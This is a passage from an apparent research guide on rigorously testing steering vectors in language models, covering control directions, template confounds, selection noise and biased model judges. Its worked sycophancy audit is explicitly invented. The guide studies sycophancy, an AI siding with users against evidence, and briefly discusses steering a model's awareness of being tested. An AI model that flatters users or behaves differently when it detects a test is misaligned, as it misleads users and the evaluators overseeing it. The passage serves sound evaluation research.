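These vectors therefore don't carry a general signal for "the correct answer". But this isn't strong evidence that their original effect was a label artifact. They came from prompts whose answers were ordinary words, such as Spanish translations, so switching to arbitrary labels also changed the task. A vector that helps a model translate "dog" as "perro" could work well for translation without helping the model choose between two labels. The test by Gao and colleagues is more relevant to directions fitted on answer letters, because they reassigned the same letters they had used for fitting.

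Yuan and Vlachos renamed the labels, as "Yes" and "No" or as "A" and "B", and Llama still missed every contradiction, so the original failure doesn't depend on the word "contradiction". They did not swap the labels. To test the vector, they could have told the model to write "contradiction" when the hypothesis follows and "entailment" when it conflicts. If the vector only pushes the model towards a label, it would then hurt on exactly the rules where it had seemed to help, provided that the model could follow the reversed instruction.

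### Other vectors of the same length

Shih and colleagues also steered with a vector from a different task, which can reveal a general push like the one suspected in Nadaf's word-task vectors. They tested one task on each of two models, changing verbs from present to past tense on Qwen2.5 7B and translating English to Spanish on Llama 3.1 8B.

Shih and colleagues chose tasks, layers and strengths at which steering worked well, then tested 64 new prompts per model, each with ten worked examples whose answers were scrambled. The score is based on the margin between the right answer and a wrong one from the same set, for example two Spanish words, so a vague push towards Spanish shouldn't raise it. For comparison, they also copied activations from a prompt with correct examples into every later layer, which gave the right answer on all 64 prompts. A score of 1 means that a vector raised the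 margin as much as this copying did.

| Vector, all at the same length within a model | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The other task's function vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Difference between correct and scrambled versions of the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of such differences over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
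| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

On Llama, only the task's own vector worked well. On Qwen, the other three structured vectors, including the one from another task, did at least as well as the task's own. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so we can't conclude that the other vectors are better, but these results give no good reason to call Qwen's vector a past-tense vector. It may push the model more generally to use the word in the question, which would help because the wrong answers are past-tense forms of other verbs.

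Comparing Qwen's task vector only with the random vector would not have revealed this, because the task vector scored about three times as high as the random one. The contrast between the models comes from one task each, so it could just as well be due to the tasks.

In this comparison, the task's own vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and scrambled prompts on Qwen, and 26 times as long on Llama. When scaled down to that typical length, they scored only 0.007 and 0.017. Copying in the activations from the correct prompt at a single layer didn't help either, scoring 0.014 and −0.015. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector has recreated the model's normal state during the task.

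Shih and colleagues also added a vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, in 14 cases across four word tasks. If the model had quickly turned the vector into its own representation of the task, the effect should have survived an early subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

### What each control direction rules out

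A control direction shares only some properties with the vector under test. The shared properties determine which explanations a comparison can rule out.

| Control | What it shares with the tested vector | What a clear win over it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Length | Any push of this size would have the same effect | Damage specific to the tested vector, and every confound |
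| Shuffled labels | Examples, method and length | The effect doesn't depend on which examples are positive | Anything that differs between positives and negatives |
| Random vector with matched disturbance | Amount of change in unrelated outputs | The effect is a by-product of general disruption | Every confound |
| Another behaviour's vector, same template | Method and template | A push common to all vectors from this template | Confounds in this behaviour's data only |
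| Vector from the suspected confound alone | Method and that confound | That confound explains the whole effect | Other confounds |

The random vector is the weakest of these controls. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, with any given direction, so it contains almost none of the behaviour or of any confound.

Shuffled labels provide a stricter test. Instead of always subtracting the negative activations from the positive ones, the researcher decides at random for each pair which to subtract from which. Any difference that goes with the positive label should then cancel on average. But researchers usually rescale the shuffled vector to the length of the original, which also enlarges whatever remains by chance. If the differences have a typical length $L$, the typical cosine between a shuffled vector and the original $v$ is at least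 about

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{L}$$

In Braun's data, this ratio was about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable. So a shuffled vector often has a substantial component along the original direction, but that component is as likely to point the opposite way as the same way. Using more pairs doesn't make the component relatively smaller, because it shrinks at the same rate as the rest of the shuffled vector.

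This probably explains an odd result in Yuan and Vlachos's study, where a vector made with shuffled labels also fixed 100% of the contradictions. They point out that it still lay along the label direction. That must be part of the explanation, but a different shuffle could have pointed the other way, towards the "entailment" that the model was already writing. A researcher therefore needs many shuffled vectors, and should look at both their average and their spread.

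### Results from matched controls

Raj made these comparisons on a much larger scale, with four models and seven behaviours. He or she fixed 109 combinations of layer and strength before testing and, for each one, drew 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 shuffled vectors and 20 random vectors with matched disturbance.

The disturbance measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities without steering, $p_0$, with those under steering, $p_\beta$:

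$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\Vert\, p_\beta) = \sum_w p_0(w)\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p_\beta(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 if steering changes nothing. Raj averaged it over 48 prompts about the other six behaviours, and adjusted the strength $\beta$ of each random vector until its divergence was within 10% of the real direction's. This worked in 94.7% of attempts. Matching the divergence is useful because a random vector may disturb the output much less than a real direction of the same length.

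The real directions moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). The control figures below combine Raj's results for the four models.

| Control | Mean gain | Settings where the real direction beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, matched disturbance | 0.003 | 84% |

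The control averages are all near zero, so neither the size of the push nor general disruption explains the gain of 0.124. The shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat in individual settings, particularly on Llama 3.1, where the real direction beat their 97.5th percentile in only 53% of cases. We would expect this if shuffled vectors contain a good deal of the real direction with a random sign. With only 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is close to the best draw, which will usually have the right sign. The 72% is therefore only weak evidence against the real directions.

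Raj also steered with each behaviour's direction and measured the other six behaviours. All seven use two-option questions, so if steering had an effect tied to that template, the other behaviours should change too. At one fixed relative strength, the average absolute change in the other behaviours peaked at 0.036 near the middle of the network and was between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths tested. This is some evidence against a large shared effect, but the gain of 0.124 was measured at different strengths, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. Averaging over questions where the matching answer is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B" would also hide a constant push towards one letter.

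### When a random vector has effects of its own

Raj's random vectors had almost no average effect, but random vectors may have an effect on other measures. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters, and used the probe's direction to steer OLMo 3.1 32B. They generated 100 stories for each condition, all from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model then labelled the events in the stories without being told which were steered.

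At the second-highest of six strengths, steering towards social events raised their average share by 17.1 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24.4. At the highest strength, the changes were 26.1 and 32.7 points. But a random vector of the same length also lowered the share at both strengths. Some of the fall from steering away may therefore come from adding any vector of that length, and the rise from steering towards social events may understate the direction's effect. For example, if the random vector lowered the share by 5 points at the second-highest strength, the rise relative to it would be 22.1 points and the fall 19.4.

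The steered stories still differed from the random ones in the intended way on both sides, so the steering direction does have an effect of its own. But Jung and colleagues used only one random vector, and another might have had a different effect. Testing several random vectors, as in Raj's study, would show how typical its effect was.

Their pilot on Gemma 4 31B shows that a steering vector can outperform a random vector of equal length by damaging the model's output. At a middling strength, steering away from social events lowered their share by 13.9 points, but 29 of the 30 stories had degenerated, and seven contained no events and so counted as zero. Steering towards social events also lowered the share, by 11.7 points. None of the stories written with the random vector degenerated. Steering in both directions revealed the problem, and a random vector matched for disturbance rather than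 length might have done so too.

### Why an artifact direction beats random vectors

A template or style artifact should beat random vectors just as a behaviour direction does, because it is also a consistent direction with a consistent effect. This limits every control based on a random vector. In Yuan and Vlachos's tests, the vector that pushed towards "contradiction" changed every answer on some tasks, while random vectors of equal length, and others perpendicular to it, left the model's answers unchanged.

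A large margin over random vectors doesn't show that a direction is free of the template component either. In the earlier worked example, moving along the behaviour component raised the score on two-option questions by 0.5 per unit, and moving along the template component raised it by 1 per unit. At length 1, the pure behaviour direction gains 0.5, the template direction gains 1, and the confounded direction $b + 2.4t$ gains $2.9/2.6$, or about 1.12. A random vector gains roughly nothing, so ranking these three directions by their margin over random vectors would put the confounded direction first and the pure behaviour direction last.

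Shuffling the labels can't separate the behaviour from the confound, because it removes both. Raj's vectors outperformed shuffled ones, which shows that the gain depends on some difference between positive and negative answers, but not which difference. The set also includes the refusal directions that failed to increase refusal in free text.

The control for a template artifact is a template-only vector, built by the same method as the steering vector but from examples that differ in layout and not in behaviour. If it has no effect when scaled to the same length, that template doesn't explain the steering vector's effect, though another confound could.

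This control is particularly important when steering a model's awareness of being tested, because probes for that awareness can respond mainly to layout. Using Devbunova's prompts, a researcher could average the activations on ordinary requests rewritten in benchmark format and subtract the average on the same requests in casual form. Neither set comes from a test, so the difference should contain the layout and any traces of the rewriting. If adding this difference to the model's activations changed its behaviour as much as an "evaluation awareness" vector does, layout would be enough to explain the effect. The model might still be treating the layout as a sign of a test. To find out, the researcher would also need a vector fitted on tests and ordinary requests with the same layout.

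## Designing a held-out test that can expose an artifact

Researchers can use a template-only vector to check for a confound they already suspect. A held-out test can also reveal confounds that nobody suspected, but only if the test prompts don't contain them in the same mix as the fitting prompts.

In a made-up example, a team wants to make a chat model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user against the evidence. The team fits a difference-in-means direction on two-option questions in which the user makes a false claim and one option agrees with it. It then tries 100 combinations of layer and steering strength on 50 validation questions in the same template. The best combination cuts the share of sycophantic answers from 80% to 14%.

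### Splitting by template, source and style

The validation questions are new but have the same layout as the fitting questions, so the team writes eight test templates that it does not use for fitting or tuning.

Choosing test templates at random from a larger pool isn't enough if some of the templates are very similar. Nadaf, for example, wrote two templates in each of four style groups. If a researcher picked two of the eight at random for testing, then six times out of seven each would share a style with one of the remaining templates. Holding out whole style groups prevents this. Similarly, if one language model wrote all the questions, its habits of phrasing will also appear in the test, so some test questions should come from another writer.

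A team starting from scratch should also tune on templates it did not use for fitting. Tuning on the fitting template can favour a layer and strength at which the template component has the most effect. The team in the audit tuned on its fitting template, so it can only test the layer and strength it has already chosen.

The wording of a user's message affects sycophancy considerably, even without steering. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, presented the same situations to nine models in eight versions, including a neutral one, one with a confident user and one with a distressed user. In a smaller check, adding a request for reassurance raised agreement with unsupported statements by 22 percentage points, and two paraphrases of the request raised it by an average of 20. The audit should compare steered and unsteered answers to the same prompt, because a change of wording could otherwise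 look like an effect of steering.

The test also needs both multiple-choice and free-text templates, because either kind alone can mislead. In the Llama 2 tests by Gao and colleagues, adding the sycophancy direction lowered the multiple-choice margin by 0.48, when it should have raised it, but raised the rating of written answers by 1.11. The scales differ, so only the signs are comparable. Someone using only multiple-choice templates would have rejected a direction that worked in free text.

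A direction's failure in a new template is weak evidence of an artifact if the model can't follow that template. When Gao and colleagues reassigned answer labels, they required each model to pass an 80% comprehension check on the new labels. The audit can use a similar check, with easy questions that involve no disagreement.

The team adds two more sets of questions. One has 200 new questions in the old template, to show whether the original effect was real. The other uses claims on which the user is right, because a direction that makes the model contradict everyone would score very well on a test in which every user is wrong. The unsteered model nearly always agrees with these claims, as it should, so they serve as the solved task. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sycophancy in longer conversations, counts it as a failure if a model refuses to agree when the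 user's own evidence shows that the user is right.

### What tuning costs

Trying many settings and keeping the best makes the result look better than it is. Suppose that none of the 100 settings has any effect, and that the model gives a sycophantic answer half the time. With 50 validation questions, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 percentage points. If the 100 results are independent and roughly normal, the best will be about 2.5 standard errors better than average. A useless setting would then appear to reduce sycophancy by about 18 points.

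Neighbouring layers and strengths often produce similar answers to the same questions, so real settings aren't independent. If the 100 settings behave like ten independent ones, the expected error falls to about 11 points. Using 200 validation questions instead of 50 halves the expected error, whether or not the settings are independent.

Selection noise can also be negligible. In Raj's study, the average gain was 0.125 on validation data and 0.124 on held-out data. The validation sets contained 68 to 300 questions, and Raj scored the probability of each answer, which usually varies less than a count of yes-or-no outcomes. Selection noise is worst for weak effects on small validation sets. The 66-point fall in the audit is much too large to come from luck alone. Steering also lowers sycophancy by 64 points on the fresh questions in the old template, so selection noise would not explain the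 direction failing elsewhere.

### Freezing the settings

Before the final test, the team should fix the vector, layer, strength and token positions. It should also fix the scoring rules and decide how to treat cut-off or incoherent answers, because these choices can change the result too.

In Raj's protocol, a failure on held-out data never leads to a new choice of settings, which is the right rule for the audit. If the team doubles the strength after a poor result and reports the improved figure, it has turned its test set into a validation set. Trying other strengths afterwards can still show whether the old one was too weak, but any setting found this way needs another test on templates the team hasn't used.

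Freezing the settings also keeps tuning from biasing the estimate of side effects. Raj chose strengths meant to lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three capability benchmarks. Of the 55 settings with a non-zero strength, 40 both steered as intended and stayed within that limit on fresh data. But the settings chosen under this limit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which Raj had not used to choose them, by an average of 10.2 points. Although most of the individual drops were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, the average is a good reason to test some abilities that nobody used for tuning.

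### Why the templates are the sample

The team runs 50 questions in each of the eight test templates, with and without steering. The table counts the answers that changed.

| Test template | Stopped siding with the user | Started siding with the user | Fall in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options marked 1 and 2 | 31 | 0 | 62 points |
| Yes-or-no question | 25 | 0 | 50 points |
| Lettered options in legal prose | 17 | 0 | 34 points |
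| Open question, neutral user | 10 | 0 | 20 points |
| Open question, user claims expertise | 5 | 1 | 8 points |
| Open question, distressed user | 3 | 1 | 4 points |
| User objects to a correct answer | 1 | 4 | −6 points |
| Feedback on a draft with an error | 1 | 7 | −12 points |

The average fall is 20 points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 25 points if the 400 pairs of answers are treated as independent. That interval may be too narrow for templates the team hasn't tried, because it has tried only eight.

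Questions in the same template tend to respond alike. The within-template correlation $\rho$ measures how similar their responses are, from 0 if the template makes no difference to 1 if every question in a template responds identically. For $k$ templates with $n$ questions each, the number of independent outputs that would carry the same information is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{kn}{1 + \rho(n-1)}$$

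The denominator is the design effect, a correction from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model evaluations. In the audit, $\rho$ is about 0.3, so the design effect is $1 + 0.3 \times 49 = 15.7$, and the 400 outputs are equivalent to about 25 independent ones.

Adding more questions per template would barely help. With 500 questions in each of the eight templates, the 4,000 outputs would be equivalent to about 27 independent ones, which is already close to $8/0.3$, the limit for any number of questions. Spreading the original 400 questions over 40 templates, with ten in each, would raise the effective number of independent outputs to 108.

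The correlation in this formula is between the changes caused by steering. Some templates may produce more sycophancy than others with or without steering, but that difference cancels when the team subtracts the unsteered result from the steered one.

### Resampling templates

To get an interval that reflects the choice of templates, the team can resample them:

1. Calculate the fall in sycophancy for each template.
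2. Draw eight templates at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the falls for the templates drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

For the audit, this gives an interval of roughly 3 to 38 points. Even that is probably too narrow, because eight templates are too few to estimate well how much templates vary. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for methods of this kind, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal 5% error rate give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. An interval based on the $t$ distribution allows for the small number of templates and runs from −2 to 42 points, so the team can't be confident that the average effect on new templates is positive.

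One alternative to resampling is to use clustered standard errors, which increase with the correlation inside each group, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that these also fail when an evaluation is small, and recommends a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. None of these methods can make up for having few templates.

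What to resample depends on the claim. Huang and colleagues resample whole situations and keep all eight versions of each one, so their intervals describe how results might change with new situations under the same eight kinds of wording. That suits their question, but it wouldn't show whether a steering direction works under a ninth kind of wording. If the audit uses the same 50 questions in every template, the team should resample both questions and templates, since a question that produces unusual results in one template may do so in the others.

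### Reporting more than the average

The average drop of 20 points is close to the result for only one template, the neutral open question. Sycophancy falls by an average of 49 points in the three templates where the model chooses between given answers, but by only 3 points in the five where it writes its own. With five choice templates and three open ones, and the same average effects, the overall average would have been about 31 points. Because the overall average depends on which templates the researcher wrote, the two kinds need separate figures.

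The result for the worst template matters to anyone who has to rely on the direction. Here that template is feedback on drafts, where steering increases sycophancy by 12 points. This figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight changed answers, seven of which became more sycophantic. If steering were equally likely to change an answer either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, and more often in the worst of eight templates. The team should test fresh questions in this template before concluding that steering increases sycophancy there.

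The share of anti-steerable examples shows whether an average gain hides individual harm. In the audit, 13 of 400 answers (about 3%) became sycophantic, but 11 of the 13 came from two templates. This count misses examples where steering moved the model the wrong way without changing its answer. To detect these shifts in choice questions, the team can use the logit difference, as Tan and colleagues did. For written answers, it can sample several answers per prompt with and without steering and compare the shares that side with the user.

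### When the judge makes the same mistake

The team can score multiple-choice questions by reading the chosen option, but written answers need a judge, which is usually another language model. Tone and length can affect the judge's scores, and steering may change both. A direction that changes only style could therefore appear to produce the behaviour in every free-text template.

Suppose that 40% of the model's written answers are sycophantic both with and without steering, and that the judge detects 90% of them in each case. Without steering, the answers are warm, and the judge wrongly marks 30% of the non-sycophantic ones as sycophantic. Steering makes the answers colder, which lowers this error to 5%. The measured rate of sycophancy therefore falls from 54% to 39%, although the model sides with users as often as before.

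A judge with constant error rates would do less harm. If $s$ is the share of sycophantic answers it detects and $f$ is the share of acceptable answers it wrongly marks, the measured change is

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (s - f)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, a real fall of 20 points would appear as 12. The judge would understate the effect but couldn't create one unless its error rate changed with steering, which would be a more serious problem.

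*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that when Gemma 3 1B was steered towards "evil", the measured presence of the concept rose at first because the judge accepted outputs containing words such as "cold" and "sad". The paper corrected this by revising the judge prompt. An auditor relying on the original scores would have credited the vector with an effect it didn't yet have.

Format and length can also sway judge models in ordinary judging tasks. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with identical content in plain prose and in markdown. On 30 pairs, four of five judge models preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judge models favour longer answers, and do so more than humans. In these studies, judges mostly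 choose the better answer, so the figures don't carry over directly to sycophancy scores.

Sycophancy is particularly hard to judge because it is easy to confuse with kindness. Huang and colleagues compared a GPT-4-based judge with human labels on 500 written answers. The two agreed on 86.4% of the clear cases and disagreed most often about answers that expressed empathy without clearly endorsing the user's view, or that mixed some validation with later qualifications. *PersistBench* (2026) found exact agreement on only 27 of 50 sycophancy ratings, but agreement on 39 of 50 when the question was just whether the answer was acceptable.

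Other papers report that model judges match humans more closely. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), model ratings of flattery and agreement correlated with human ratings at least about as well as human ratings did with each other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.58 between judge and humans for the rating method used in AxBench, compared with 0.57 among humans. These results suggest that the judges are generally competent, but they don't answer the audit's question, because an overall correlation can stay high even if a judge makes different errors on steered and unsteered answers.

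Pulipaka and colleagues score separately whether the model's position follows the evidence and whether it accurately acknowledges the user's feelings. This makes it easier to distinguish a model that has become more truthful from one that has only become colder, because the colder model scores lower on the second scale and no higher on the first. The audit should use both scales, although a judge could still let warmth affect its score for truthfulness.

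### Blind human checks

People should label a sample of steered and unsteered answers from every template without knowing which are which. The team can then calculate the judge's error rates for each condition. If people find 50 acceptable answers in each condition, error rates of 30% and 5% would differ by about 3.5 standard errors, which is large enough to notice, but a difference of five percentage points would be easy to miss.

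Gao and colleagues had two blinded annotators score 180 answers covering every combination of model, behaviour and steering strength, with a third annotator to settle disagreements. The median of their three judge models correlated with the human scores at 0.927. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), three people reviewed each of 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs. The study randomised the order and whether the question asked for more of the intended trait or of its opposite, so that reviewers could not learn which answer to expect. Chance-corrected agreement between the judge and the majority of reviewers was 0.62.

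The judge model should also be blinded. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) shows its judge an unsteered output, a steered output and an output produced with a random direction, unlabelled and in shuffled order.

How closely a judge's ratings match people's also depends on the trait. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), 30 people rated 200 steered and unsteered requests. Their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.798 for brevity but only 0.439 for informality. The people also agreed less with each other about informality, so judge error doesn't fully explain the lower correlation. As steering strength increased, the average score across the three traits rated rose by 1.54 points for the humans and 1.76 for the judge, although the judge gave lower scores throughout. A judge can therefore give inaccurate absolute scores and still measure the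 change fairly well.

### Length-matched comparisons

If steering shortens answers, the team can compare only pairs in which the steered and unsteered answers have similar lengths. This is easy to do, but it can remove part of a real effect. A less sycophantic answer may be shorter because it leaves out the flattery, and matching on length would then discard the clearest improvements.

Editing the answers is a cleaner test. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in score between inputs that differ only in surface features, and tests for it with edits such as adding a few phrases that don't alter the meaning. The team can edit the unsteered answers to match the shorter length and cooler tone of the steered ones, while keeping each answer's verdict on the user's claim. If the judge called 54% of the original answers sycophantic and 41% of the edited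 ones, surface features would account for 13 of the 15 points in the earlier example. People should check that the edits preserve the verdicts.

The audit should report failed answers next to the sycophancy scores, because excluding them can hide damage done by steering. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) notes that steering towards longer reasoning can cause more failures, and that the failed texts can be disproportionately long. Dropping them would make the remaining answers look shorter and more successful, so the study reports the failure rate alongside the length. Raj excluded 12 of 288 matched sets of answers because at least one answer in each never finished. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, in two combinations of behaviour and steering direction. Removing the whole set keeps the comparison balanced, but it also removes cases in which steering may have done the most damage.

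### Reading the result

The invented direction works on new questions in the old template and in three other choice templates, but has little average effect on written answers. So its effect doesn't depend on the exact letters "A" and "B", but does seem to depend on having an answer to choose. When the user is right, steering in the choice templates lowers correct agreement from 96% to 61%. The direction probably pushes the model towards the disagreeing option whether or not the evidence supports it, so the team shouldn't describe it as a direction that reduces sycophancy. A lower steering strength might do less damage.

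Other audits could give clearer patterns.

| Pattern | New questions, old template | New templates | Questions where the user is right | Reading it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works only in the fitting template | Works | Fails | Any result | The effect depends on the template. A confound is a likely cause, but the strength may be wrong for new templates, or the model may represent sycophancy differently in them. |
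| Works everywhere but damages solved tasks | Works | Works | Correct agreement falls | The direction may push towards disagreement in general, or the strength may be too high. The lower sycophancy score isn't evidence of better judgement. |
| Fails everywhere new | Fails | Fails | Any result | The validation gain probably came from selection noise or quirks of the questions used. The result doesn't show that the template was to blame. |
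| Passes all | Works | Works | Correct agreement is unchanged | The direction reduces sycophancy on prompts like those tested, if blind human checks support the scores. It may still contain confounds common to all the templates. |
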